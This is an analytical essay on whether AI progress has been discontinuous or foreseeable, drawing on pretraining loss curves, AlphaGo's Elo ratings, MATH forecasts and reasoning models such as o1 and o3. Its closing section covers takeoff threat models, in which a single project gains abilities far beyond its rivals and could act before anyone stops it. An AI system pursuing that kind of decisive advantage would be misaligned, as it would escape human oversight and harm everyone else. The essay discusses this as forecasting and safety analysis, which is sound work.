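AI Impacts would count only records and measure each one from the previous record. Here the previous record was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, with a loss of about 0.876. If we date GPT-3.5 to November 2022, the record loss had been falling by about 0.05 a year. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from November 2026, it came 1.75 years after GPT-4.5. Its gain of 0.116 would have taken 2.3 years at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is only about half a year.

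Both calculations are correct. The two-line fit includes models released after GPT-4.5 that had a worse loss, which flattens the earlier line. It also counts elapsed time only from February 2026. The method based on records subtracts the stalled months too, so a catch-up barely shows. This suggests that the kink is real but that "seven times faster" reflects a recovery as well as a new pace.

### Whether the kink is an artefact

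Some of the acceleration could come from the way OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern about tokens. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they should compared with GPT-4. That would flatten the line before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger, but it wouldn't create a break in February 2026 unless the tokens changed again around then.

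The philosopher Toby Ord raised two more concerns: the curve's shape might be an artefact, and newer models train more heavily on code, which is what the test contains. OpenAI also concedes that its held-out sample is small. According to the blog, these problems probably don't explain the curve.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some reassurance about code. He measured the loss of models with downloadable weights on code, web text and miscellaneous data, and the three sets of results correlated strongly. This evidence is indirect because the models came from other companies.

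### An explanation from public facts

The LessWrong user gw (2026) thought METR had overlooked a mundane explanation (*gw's Shortform*). OpenAI was widely known to have struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. In about March 2026, close to the kink, its president Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then used computing power that had built up during that time. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be long enough for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim to know that it is what happened.

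The stall was public knowledge well before the kink. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) mentions reports that pretraining had brought disappointing returns or had been hard to scale up. It suggests as possible reasons that good data might be running out, or that more pretraining on good data might not help much.

That uncertainty affects whether the kink was foreseeable. A competent observer might expect a burst of progress if OpenAI had a technical problem that its engineers could solve, but not if pretraining had reached diminishing returns. The public evidence in 2025 fitted both explanations, so it suggested a real chance of a sharp fall in loss but didn't make one likely. OpenAI's staff could forecast this much better because they could see which experiments were working. Outsiders had never seen this particular curve, so they couldn't have forecast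 a break in it.

The facts on gw's list give the kink an ordinary explanation in hindsight, but none of them is a forecast. The nearest thing to a prediction comes from Raschka, who recalls saying throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing. That is a forecast only of direction, and it would have been just as correct if the fall had continued at 0.022 a year.

Deriving a loss figure from gw's account is easy now. Two lost years at 0.05 a year come to 0.10. Subtracting that from GPT-4.5's loss gives 0.78, close to the 0.76 that OpenAI reached. Subtracting it from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 gives 0.80, which is less close. Choosing the rate and starting point today is fitting a curve to a known result, so the answer would deserve credit only if someone had chosen them in 2025.

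A backlog can be used up only once, so if a backlog explains the kink, it should turn out to be mostly a one-time drop in the loss, which should then fall more slowly again. If AI has instead begun to speed up the research itself, the slope should stay steep or get steeper. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

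The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at 0.156 a year, but would take nearly three years at 0.022. If OpenAI keeps publishing results on the same test, those available by the end of 2027 should show which rate is right. A few more months of steep progress wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI may not have used up the backlog yet.

### Anthropic's curve

gw's account relies on troubles specific to OpenAI, so it can also be checked against a second laboratory. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, shows Anthropic's loss curve from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model brought a large drop in loss, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

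The two companies test on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

We would expect this if much of OpenAI's kink was a recovery from a stall that Anthropic didn't have. But gw's account doesn't explain why Anthropic would speed up at all. If its acceleration is real, something common to both laboratories probably contributed, such as better training methods or help from AI.

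### Why the capability indices show no matching break

The sevenfold acceleration isn't visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, or in METR's own equivalent, even though lower loss ought to make models more capable. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises: models differ in how well they use the tokens they write before answering, and improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves.

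Kaplan's comparison of models shows the effect clearly. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures, which use Anthropic's version of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Ivanov found a similar pattern in 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with equal loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best such models were improving.

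An invented example shows how lower loss and better use of tokens could add up to a steady trend. Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year throughout, and a fall in loss of 0.022 is worth 2 points. Before 2026, lower loss would add 2 points a year and better use of tokens the other 13. Afterwards, a fall of 0.156 would add about 14 points, leaving about 1 for better use of tokens.

The example also shows the main weakness of METR's explanation, which requires improvements in token use to slow at about the time the loss starts improving faster, and by about the right amount. That would be quite a coincidence, unless OpenAI moved people and computing power from one kind of work to the other. METR presents the idea only as a possibility, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. A simpler explanation is that nine months is too short to detect a change of slope in a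 noisy index.

Someone who had forecast OpenAI's loss curve perfectly in 2025, including the kink, could still have been astonished by what the models could do. OpenAI says that a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that it expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A claim about everyone is hard to verify, but his point seems right.

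## Surprises on the trend and off it: Go and mathematics

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. A few people foresaw the advance, but the press reported that experts had expected to wait another ten years or more, and AlphaGo became a standard example of an unforeseen advance in AI. It is still unclear how far it broke the trend.

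### What experts had predicted for Go

Between the two matches, Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) examined the ten-year figure. Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone was among the best before AlphaGo, had given that estimate. But Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts, and the opinions he had heard varied a lot. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, had told him a year earlier that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Around the same time, experts at a gathering on game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

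The most specific forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita. In 2011 he extrapolated from the past progress of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years, which was off by one year.

Yamashita deserves credit for this forecast, though perhaps less than it seems. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have changed the date if he had redone the calculation in early 2015. Brundage was also looking for good forecasts after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, when they were easiest to notice. Bowling's forecast would have looked just as good if the win had come in 2019. Still, a competent observer in 2014 could have given a win by 2016 a modest chance, though much depended on whether a rich company would try.

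### Strength with and without the extra hardware

Programmers rate Go programs on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. DeepMind tested many versions of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. The smallest, with a single graphics processor, scored about 2,200, only slightly above the best earlier programs. The largest, with 280 graphics processors and 1,920 CPUs, scored well over 3,000.

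So hardware alone added more than 800 points. Christiano later estimated that earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so the extra hardware was equivalent to about four years of progress. Brundage could find no earlier program that used nearly as much hardware. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while a rival team at Facebook had one or two.

srconstantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, notes that in DeepMind's tests exponential growth in hardware bought only roughly linear growth in Elo. A regular relationship of this kind would have let DeepMind's staff predict much of AlphaGo's strength from the size of the machine they planned to use. Outsiders knew neither the relationship nor the plan.

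Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported record, and that it may not have departed at all from a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort. The adjustment makes sense for measuring how much the algorithms had improved. But a capability can also jump because a company suddenly decides to spend far more than anyone before, so adjusting for that spending removes part of what an observer of AI progress wants to measure.

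### Why Christiano and Yudkowsky saw different jumps

In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky went over the figures in an online discussion. Christiano took the earlier rate of progress from Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which found that algorithms tend to improve in small steps that form a fairly smooth curve. For Go the rate was about one stone a year. (A stone is a unit of handicap, and DeepMind counted it as 230 Elo points.)

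By Christiano's figures, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012. Four years of progress at the old rate would have produced about the same gain, and extra computing power accounted for one of those stones. The best humans were only another one or two stones stronger, so the old trend would have reached them between 2017 and 2019. AlphaGo therefore beat Lee Sedol one to three years ahead of that trend.

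The jump looks much bigger if we measure it from a later version. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 program. By the same method as before,

D = 3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years

Christiano subtracted at least two years for hardware, and some more because self-play tends to inflate programs' ratings. His estimate rose from five or six years to seven to nine, and he later settled on ten. Every revision went against his own side of the argument. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate starting at ten years, so whether Go reaches that threshold depends on which version of AlphaGo is measured and on a couple of uncertain corrections.

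Yudkowsky suspected that the unit was another smooth abstraction, chosen afterwards to make AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014 and that his "stones" were just fixed amounts of Elo, which seems to answer the charge of hindsight. Yudkowsky also doubted that the 2012 programs had been as strong as a 5-dan amateur. If they were weaker, the jump was larger. Nobody had kept records for Go as careful as those for chess.

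They also differed about what the jump meant. Christiano, who expects smooth progress mainly in crowded fields, pointed out that few people had worked on Go. He therefore didn't think AlphaGo was much evidence about large industries, and he gave little weight to one expert's bad forecast. Yudkowsky thought advanced AI could well resemble a new invention more than an established industry, a question that Go ratings can't settle.

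Over a longer period, progress looks steady. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) found that programs took more than 30 years to improve from human beginner level to surpassing the best professionals.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

Mathematics has produced three surprises since then, each on a different kind of measure. The first involved MATH, a 2021 set of problems from school mathematics contests. The best model at the time got about 7% of them right.

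That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. For June 2022 they predicted 12.7% on MATH, but a Google model called Minerva scored 50.3%. They had predicted about 52% for June 2025, so Minerva reached roughly that level three years early.

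They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They expected scores to rise from 44% to 57%, but models reached 68%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. If the four benchmarks were independent and the intervals were well calibrated, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time. But progress on AI benchmarks tends to be correlated, so two misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than that figure suggests.

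In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt says that he and the experts he had talked to also underestimated progress. In 2021 he had been surprised by how optimistic the forecasters were, and he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%.

Minerva had no trend to break, because the benchmark was about a year old and had hardly any earlier results. AI Impacts would leave out such a case. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) says only that progress was much faster than predicted.

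Other benchmarks might have given forecasters a hint of the jump on MATH. A reader commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) suggested looking at how quickly scores usually rise after researchers publish a new test. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. The reader admitted to having thought of this afterwards, and one matching example could be a coincidence. But a careful forecaster could have made this check in 2021 with a few dozen benchmarks.

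The forecasters did not know that Minerva would write out its working before answering, a technique that researchers only made popular in early 2022. So in 2021, a large rise within a year was probably foreseeable as a real possibility, but not as the likely outcome.

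## Both questions applied to reasoning models

Minerva wrote out its working because researchers had put worked examples in its prompt. Two years later OpenAI trained a model to reason in writing at much greater length. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, together with a smaller model, o1-mini. People still disagree about whether these models broke the trend in AI progress and whether specialists should have predicted them.

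### What o1 and o3 changed

o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model. A chatbot such as GPT-4o starts its answer at once, whereas o1 may write out its reasoning for minutes first. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from soon after the release, Lightman recalls early outputs in which the model wrote that something was wrong, stepped back and tried another route. The team called this backtracking. Lightman hadn't expected it from a model that only predicts one token after another.

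The gains were largest in mathematics and programming. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. Brown thinks this is because extra thinking helps most when a right answer is easier to recognise than to find. For example, a finished Sudoku is easy to check, so it helps to try many possibilities, but someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan can't work it out by thinking longer.

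OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used, both in training and in answering. Developers could now scale up these uses of computation as well as pretraining. OpenAI announced o3, a stronger model of the same kind, in December 2024 and released it the following April. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4o had scored about 5%. The announced version of o3 scored 76%, or 88% with about 172 times as much computation.

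### How far ahead of the trend they were

Individual tests like these exaggerate jumps because developers quote the tests whose scores rose most. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks and shows smaller jumps. The table uses scores from Epoch AI, which sorts the record-setting models into reasoning and non-reasoning.

| Date | Best reasoning model | Best non-reasoning model | Gap |
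|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | None | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | |
| September 2024 | o1-mini, 136.6 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.7 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | 7.5 |
| April 2025 | o3, 147.1 | GPT-4.5, 137.6 | 9.4 |

Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year. o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points after twelve weeks, so by AI Impacts' formula the discontinuity is

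6.6 / 6 − 0.23 ≈ 0.9 years

The earlier rate is uncertain, though. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by only 3 points a year, which would make the jump equal to two years of progress. If the earlier rate was 8 points a year, as Epoch AI estimated from a longer record, the jump equals about seven months of progress. Epoch warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. All of these figures are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

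The gap in the table also keeps widening, so the reasoning models brought a faster rate of improvement as well as a jump. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and that rate has lasted. The best score rose by 12.5 points in the ten months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year.

The same scores suggest that o1 does not explain all of this. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points from March 2023 to April 2024, then by 10 points in the following eleven months. Progress in non-reasoning models therefore sped up too, starting before o1 came out. Part of the difference between the two periods may be noise, since the 90% interval for the first GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. But an earlier Epoch AI analysis, which fitted a single change in slope to the whole record, also dated the acceleration to April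 2024, five months before o1-preview.

### Eight curves for four metrics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the question more thoroughly, using four metrics. The first was the ECI, and the second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. The third was an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

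To combine mathematics tests of very different difficulty, Epoch estimated an ability θ for each model. The model's chance of answering a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When a = 1, a model exactly level with a question gets it right half the time, a model one unit above it 73% of the time, and a model two units above it 88%. The scale reduces the distortion that appears when raw scores approach 100%.

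Epoch then fitted eight curves to each metric. Here y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Form | Does it contain a break? |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | No |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Yes, in both level and slope |
| Line with an optional kink | One line, or two that meet at a date the data choose | In slope, if the kink earns its place |
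| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | No, it speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | No, it speeds up steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | No, it speeds up smoothly |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | No, it speeds up smoothly |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | No, until it reaches infinity at t₀ |

To guard against overfitting, Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted scores for the next six months and recorded the typical error. It then added one more model, refitted the curves and repeated this to the end of the record. Epoch chose the six-month horizon beforehand, though it also computed errors for other horizons up to a year.

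The reasoning split predicted best on three of the four metrics. Reasoning models started higher than non-reasoning models and improved two to three times as fast. The main conclusions held across all four ways Epoch prepared the data. One of these filled in the days between record-setting models, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

A single trend line did best on WeirdML. One possible reason is that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break, just as two years of ImageNet results were hardly enough to show one for AlexNet.

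These results are good evidence that progress sped up. They are weaker evidence of a break, because on each metric several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split. An analyst could use a quadratic, for example, and describe the same scores as a steady acceleration with no break at any date. Choosing between the split and a smooth curve is similar to choosing between the exponential and the hyperbola for the *Great Eastern*.

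The split also has an advantage in this comparison because it uses a label marking each model as reasoning or non-reasoning. In June 2024 the reasoning group was empty, so nobody could have used the split to predict o1. Its good performance shows that the distinction helps to predict scores once a few reasoning models exist.

Epoch also cautions that the scores don't show how much each of several changes contributed. Within a few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, gave models more computation for each answer and trained them to write out their reasoning. Epoch adds that the metrics that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is therefore easiest to apply. Progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much.

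### METR's time horizons and the kinked line

METR defines an AI agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. To measure task length, METR has people with relevant expertise attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each one. The tasks range from picking out the file likely to hold a password, which takes seconds, to research engineering that takes a working day.

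If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR originally estimated that models' time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. For models from 2024 onwards, horizons seemed to double every four months, or grow eight times a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes an updated version of the test from early 2026, with longer tasks and some flawed ones removed, and estimates that horizons have recently doubled every three and a half months. At that pace, they would double almost seven times in two years. The same growth would take four years at the original seven-month pace, so models would end up two years ahead of the original trend.

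David Rein, who co-wrote METR's study, discussed the change in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, recorded in September 2025. METR's first graph, in December 2024, used only that year's models and already gave the four-month figure. The researchers found the slower trend when they added older models afterwards, so they had not found the faster one by searching a long record for a convenient breakpoint. Rein thought the four-month trend had predicted new models much better than the seven-month one, but he called fitting kinked lines to 10 or 15 points "pretty sketchy".

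An online analyst tried to test whether the kink was real with the Bayesian information criterion, which works like the Akaike score but penalizes each extra parameter more heavily in all but the smallest samples. With a dozen data points, the two parameters that a kink adds must raise the log-probability of the data by about 2.5 to justify including them, compared with 2 under the Akaike score. The kinked line scored better than the straight one. The analyst then deleted a random fifth of the points thousands of times and recorded where the kink fell each time. The median date was late April 2024, and the kink fell before mid-May in 95% of the trials.

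Critics replied that the criterion was a fairly arbitrary way to choose between two shapes, and that it would be better to start with odds on each and update them on the data. A reader who had worked with kinked regressions had warned that the date of a kink is usually unstable. The estimated dates did turn out to be lopsided, with a quarter of the trials putting the kink before late February 2024 and some putting it as far back as the start of 2023. Epoch AI, using the same benchmark, dated the acceleration to October 2024 and estimated it at 40%, compared with the 75% implied by a doubling time that falls from seven months to four.

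If the spring date is right, long chains of thought can't be the whole explanation. One suggestion, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unusual skill at software tasks in June 2024, is that developers were applying reinforcement learning to programming before they released any reasoning model. That would also fit the speed-up among non-reasoning models on the ECI.

Whether o3 broke the trend also depends on which older models are included. One critic first thought that o3 had massively overshot the seven-month trend, then partly withdrew the claim because o3 was basically on trend once GPT-2 and GPT-3 were left out. The success rate matters too. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* looked at the tasks that models complete 80% of the time and saw stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise up to o3 and then a return to the old slope, which would be a jump in level rather than a change in slope. More data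 may not settle this quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities METR cares about are becoming harder to measure.

### A break that pretraining loss missed

GPT-4o and o3 show most clearly how much the answers depend on the metric. In Kaplan's comparison, which uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss. Epoch's own version puts the gap at 18 points (128.8 for GPT-4o and 147.1 for o3), and the 90% intervals are far apart.

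o3's 18-point gain over GPT-4o on the ECI would have taken three years at the old trend of 6 points a year. o3 came out after only eleven months, so it was about two years ahead of that trend. It was behind the trend in loss, which fell by only about 0.002 over the same eleven months, or roughly one month of progress at the pre-2026 rate of 0.022 a year.

Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports nearly identical losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Only 3.7 had an extended reasoning mode, so some of the gain came from other changes after pretraining.

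The flat pretraining loss shouldn't count as evidence that reasoning models were a smooth continuation. Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which is where o1 and o3 improved. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so someone who tracked only pretraining loss would have seen little progress in that time.

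### The case that reasoning models arrived gradually

One participant in an online debate about takeoff called reasoning models arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the previous year and a half, but also "very continuous". OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, long before o1. Developers also try new methods on small models first and improve the methods over successive versions.

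The records partly support this. From June 2024 to August 2025, the best ECI score rose from 130.0 to 150.0 in six steps (136.6, 142.7, 144.6, 147.1, 147.5 and 150.0). No single model accounted for most of the rise. Someone who checked the best score only every two years would see a moderately steeper line.

But the prototype was private, an exception Christiano had allowed for. The ECI might well have climbed smoothly within OpenAI if someone had computed it for each experiment. Among public models, it rose by a year's progress in twelve weeks. Both descriptions can be true if each specifies which models it covers.

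### What chain-of-thought prompting implied

Whether outsiders could have foreseen the change depends mostly on two bodies of earlier work. One began with language models. In January 2022, Jason Wei and other researchers at Google showed that large models solve more problems if the prompt includes worked examples. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, this raised the score of Google's largest model from 18% to 57%. A few months later, another group found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the question could produce similar gains on some tests.

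Anyone who read these papers could infer the direction of progress. If a model reasons better when prompted to write out steps, it would probably reason better still if trained to do so. The papers contained only part of the mechanism, because prompting doesn't change the model, while o1 depended on reinforcement learning. They also didn't indicate when such a model would arrive.

The papers also gave little indication of how large the gains could become. They reported a single gain on each test and no rule for how much more would come from writing ten times as much. A second Google group came closer by having the model solve each problem 40 times and take the most common answer, which raised the GSM8K score from 57% to 74%. But most of that gain came from the first few attempts. A reader in 2022 could reasonably have concluded that extra computation while answering was useful, but that adding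 more soon made little difference.

### What search in games implied

Game-playing programs had shown much larger effects. Brown told Sequoia Capital that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top humans without that time. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had an Elo rating of about 5,200 when it searched ahead and about 3,000 when it did not. Brown had found something similar in poker.

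Andy Jones put a number on the exchange in 2021. Jones trained many small programs to play Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides, and varied both the computation for training and the computation for choosing moves. To keep the same playing strength, a program with a tenth of the training needed about 15 times as much computation during play. In symbols,

C_play ∝ C_train^(−1.18)

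since 10^1.18 is about 15. Read the other way, a program that thinks 1,000 times as long gains as much as it would from about 350 times more training.

This looks like a forecast of size, but it relies on a figure, 1,000 times more thinking, that we can choose today because we know what happened. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much training computation as GPT-3, so if the Hex rule held for language, 1,000 times more thinking would be worth more than a whole generation of models. o1 and o3 did turn out to be improvements on about that scale. Still, several things had to be true before anyone could apply a rule from Hex to language.

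- In a game the rules say who won. Most questions in language have no such judge, and a search that optimises a faulty judge finds answers that merely fool it.
- A Go player has about 250 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead means some 60,000 positions. A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, and two steps ahead there are 10 billion possibilities.
- A method that works in one domain may fail in another. Brown notes that the tree search behind AlphaGo doesn't work in poker, so the analogy already broke down between two games.
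- A program that searches in Go follows a procedure its designers wrote. A language model would have to learn for itself how to spend the extra time, including when to give up on an idea.

The first assumption held for mathematics and programming, where o1 was strongest. The last also held, which surprised some of the people involved. Brown recalls long discussions about how to build in backtracking and self-correction. Both abilities appeared almost by themselves when the model was allowed to think for longer, an approach that started as little more than a baseline.

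The games were therefore a good guide to the broad mechanism, but probably not to the details. When the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, it listed tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. Plain reinforcement learning on whole chains of thought had worked better. A specialist who had predicted that language models would use tree search as AlphaGo did would have been wrong about the method, despite having the right general idea.

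### Attempts that disappointed

A fair judgment of whether the jump was predictable also has to include the other approaches that looked about as promising. In 2021 OpenAI trained a second model to check proposed solutions to GSM8K problems. Picking the solution it rated highest out of 100 attempts improved scores about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. Beyond about 400 attempts, scores fell because the search began to find wrong solutions that the checker rated highly.

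In 2023 researchers at Google asked models to review and correct their own answers without outside help. GPT-4's score on GSM8K dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. That spring many programmers ran GPT-4 in open-ended loops, with no set limit on how long it could plan and act. The loops mostly got stuck or repeated the same steps. These experiments tested whether models could make good use of more time, as o1 later did, and suggested that existing models could not.

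According to Brown, many researchers lost faith in reinforcement learning after GPT-3 succeeded without it. Inside OpenAI, much of the research that led towards o1 "didn't actually pan out". Lightman had built several special-purpose systems for mathematics before the general method beat them all, and Akkaya had expected robotics to be the way forward.

### Who could have foreseen them

The best public forecast probably came from Brown. On joining OpenAI in July 2023, Brown announced a plan to make methods from game-playing AI general, and wrote that if this succeeded, language models might one day be 1,000 times better than GPT-4. As support, Brown cited Go, where search was worth about 100,000 times more training.

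| | Direction | Mechanism | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | Written steps help | Prompts, with no new training | Single gains, no rule | None |
| Search in Go and poker | Time to think helps | Search designed for one game | Up to 100,000 times more training | None |
| Jones on Hex, 2021 | Time to think helps | Tree search | 15 times more play for 10 times less training | None |
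| Brown, July 2023 | Language models will gain from thinking | A general form of the methods from games | 1,000 times better, in no stated unit | "One day" |

Brown correctly predicted the direction and, loosely, the mechanism. He gave the size without a unit, so nobody can check it, and he gave no probability. Like Hassabis and Amodei, he was predicting work he was about to do.

There is nonetheless a good argument that reasoning models were foreseeable. Language models were widely known to reason badly. Most of the few serious ways to improve them involved some mixture of longer reasoning, search and reinforcement learning, a combination that Sequoia Capital describes as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, which suggests that the route was not very obscure, although DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that a solution existed.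 The press also reported rumours about a project called Q* in November 2023 and one called Strawberry, which was o1, in July 2024.

But the people with the best information were unsure. Brown says that OpenAI's leaders believed something in this direction had to work, but that the path was never clear. Lightman admits to having less conviction before the results came in, and Akkaya says it was "definitely not obvious". Their doubts are fairly credible because they described them after succeeding, when people tend to overstate their earlier confidence out of hindsight and pride. Under American patent law, o1 would probably have counted as obvious to try but not obvious, because its success could not be reasonably expected in advance.

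These arguments conflict less once we say who was forecasting and when. By early 2024 OpenAI's researchers had working prototypes and could foresee much of what o1 would do. A specialist outside the company in mid-2023 could have foreseen the direction with some confidence. That specialist might reasonably have put the chance that a model released by the end of 2024 would reason far better by thinking for longer at 20% to 40%, though this range is only a rough judgment. At those probabilities, the release would have carried 1.3 to 2.3 bits of surprise. Someone who followed AI only through the news had no real basis for a forecast before the rumours began.

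### Their place among the four combinations

Reasoning models as a group were above the earlier trend. It is fairly clear that progress sped up during 2024, since three of Epoch's four metrics show it, although all three lean towards code and mathematics. It is less clear that there was a distinct break at o1, because smooth curves fit almost as well and some of the acceleration seems to have started in the spring. If there was a jump, it was probably equal to between half a year and two years of progress at the earlier rate.

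Reasoning models are a borderline case of foreseeability. They count as foreseeable if the standard is that a competent specialist should have taken the possibility seriously and known roughly how it would arise. If the standard also includes the size and date of the jump, they were hard to foresee, and no public forecast from before 2024 seems to have met it.

o3 is easier to place than o1. OpenAI had by then published the curves that linked o1's accuracy to computation, and Brown was telling interviewers that the direction mattered more than the model they had just released. On the ECI, o3 scored 4.4 points more than o1 after four months, almost exactly the 14 points a year that reasoning models have averaged since. A line drawn through o1-mini and o1 alone would have predicted about 150, and o3 reached 147. It was two years ahead of the old trend, but anyone who had already accepted the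 new one had little reason to be surprised.

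## Which question matters for takeoff and for warning time

People who argue about takeoff mostly want to know whether one project could overpower all the others and how long everyone else would have to prepare. Continuity and foreseeability affect these two things in different ways. Even an accurate forecast of o3 at the end of 2024 would have been little use to a government that needed two years to pass a law.

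### Whether one project can pull far ahead

Barnett argues in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* that continuity matters more than how long takeoff takes. If a single project breaks the trend and gains abilities far beyond anyone else's, it may be able to act before anyone can stop it. If progress stays on trend, each new system is only slightly better than earlier ones, most of which other people control. Christiano argues similarly that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world.

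Barnett applies this even to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. By the time a machine can design better machines than any person can, slightly weaker machines will already be helping people do so. The new machine should therefore have only a modest advantage over people working with those weaker machines.

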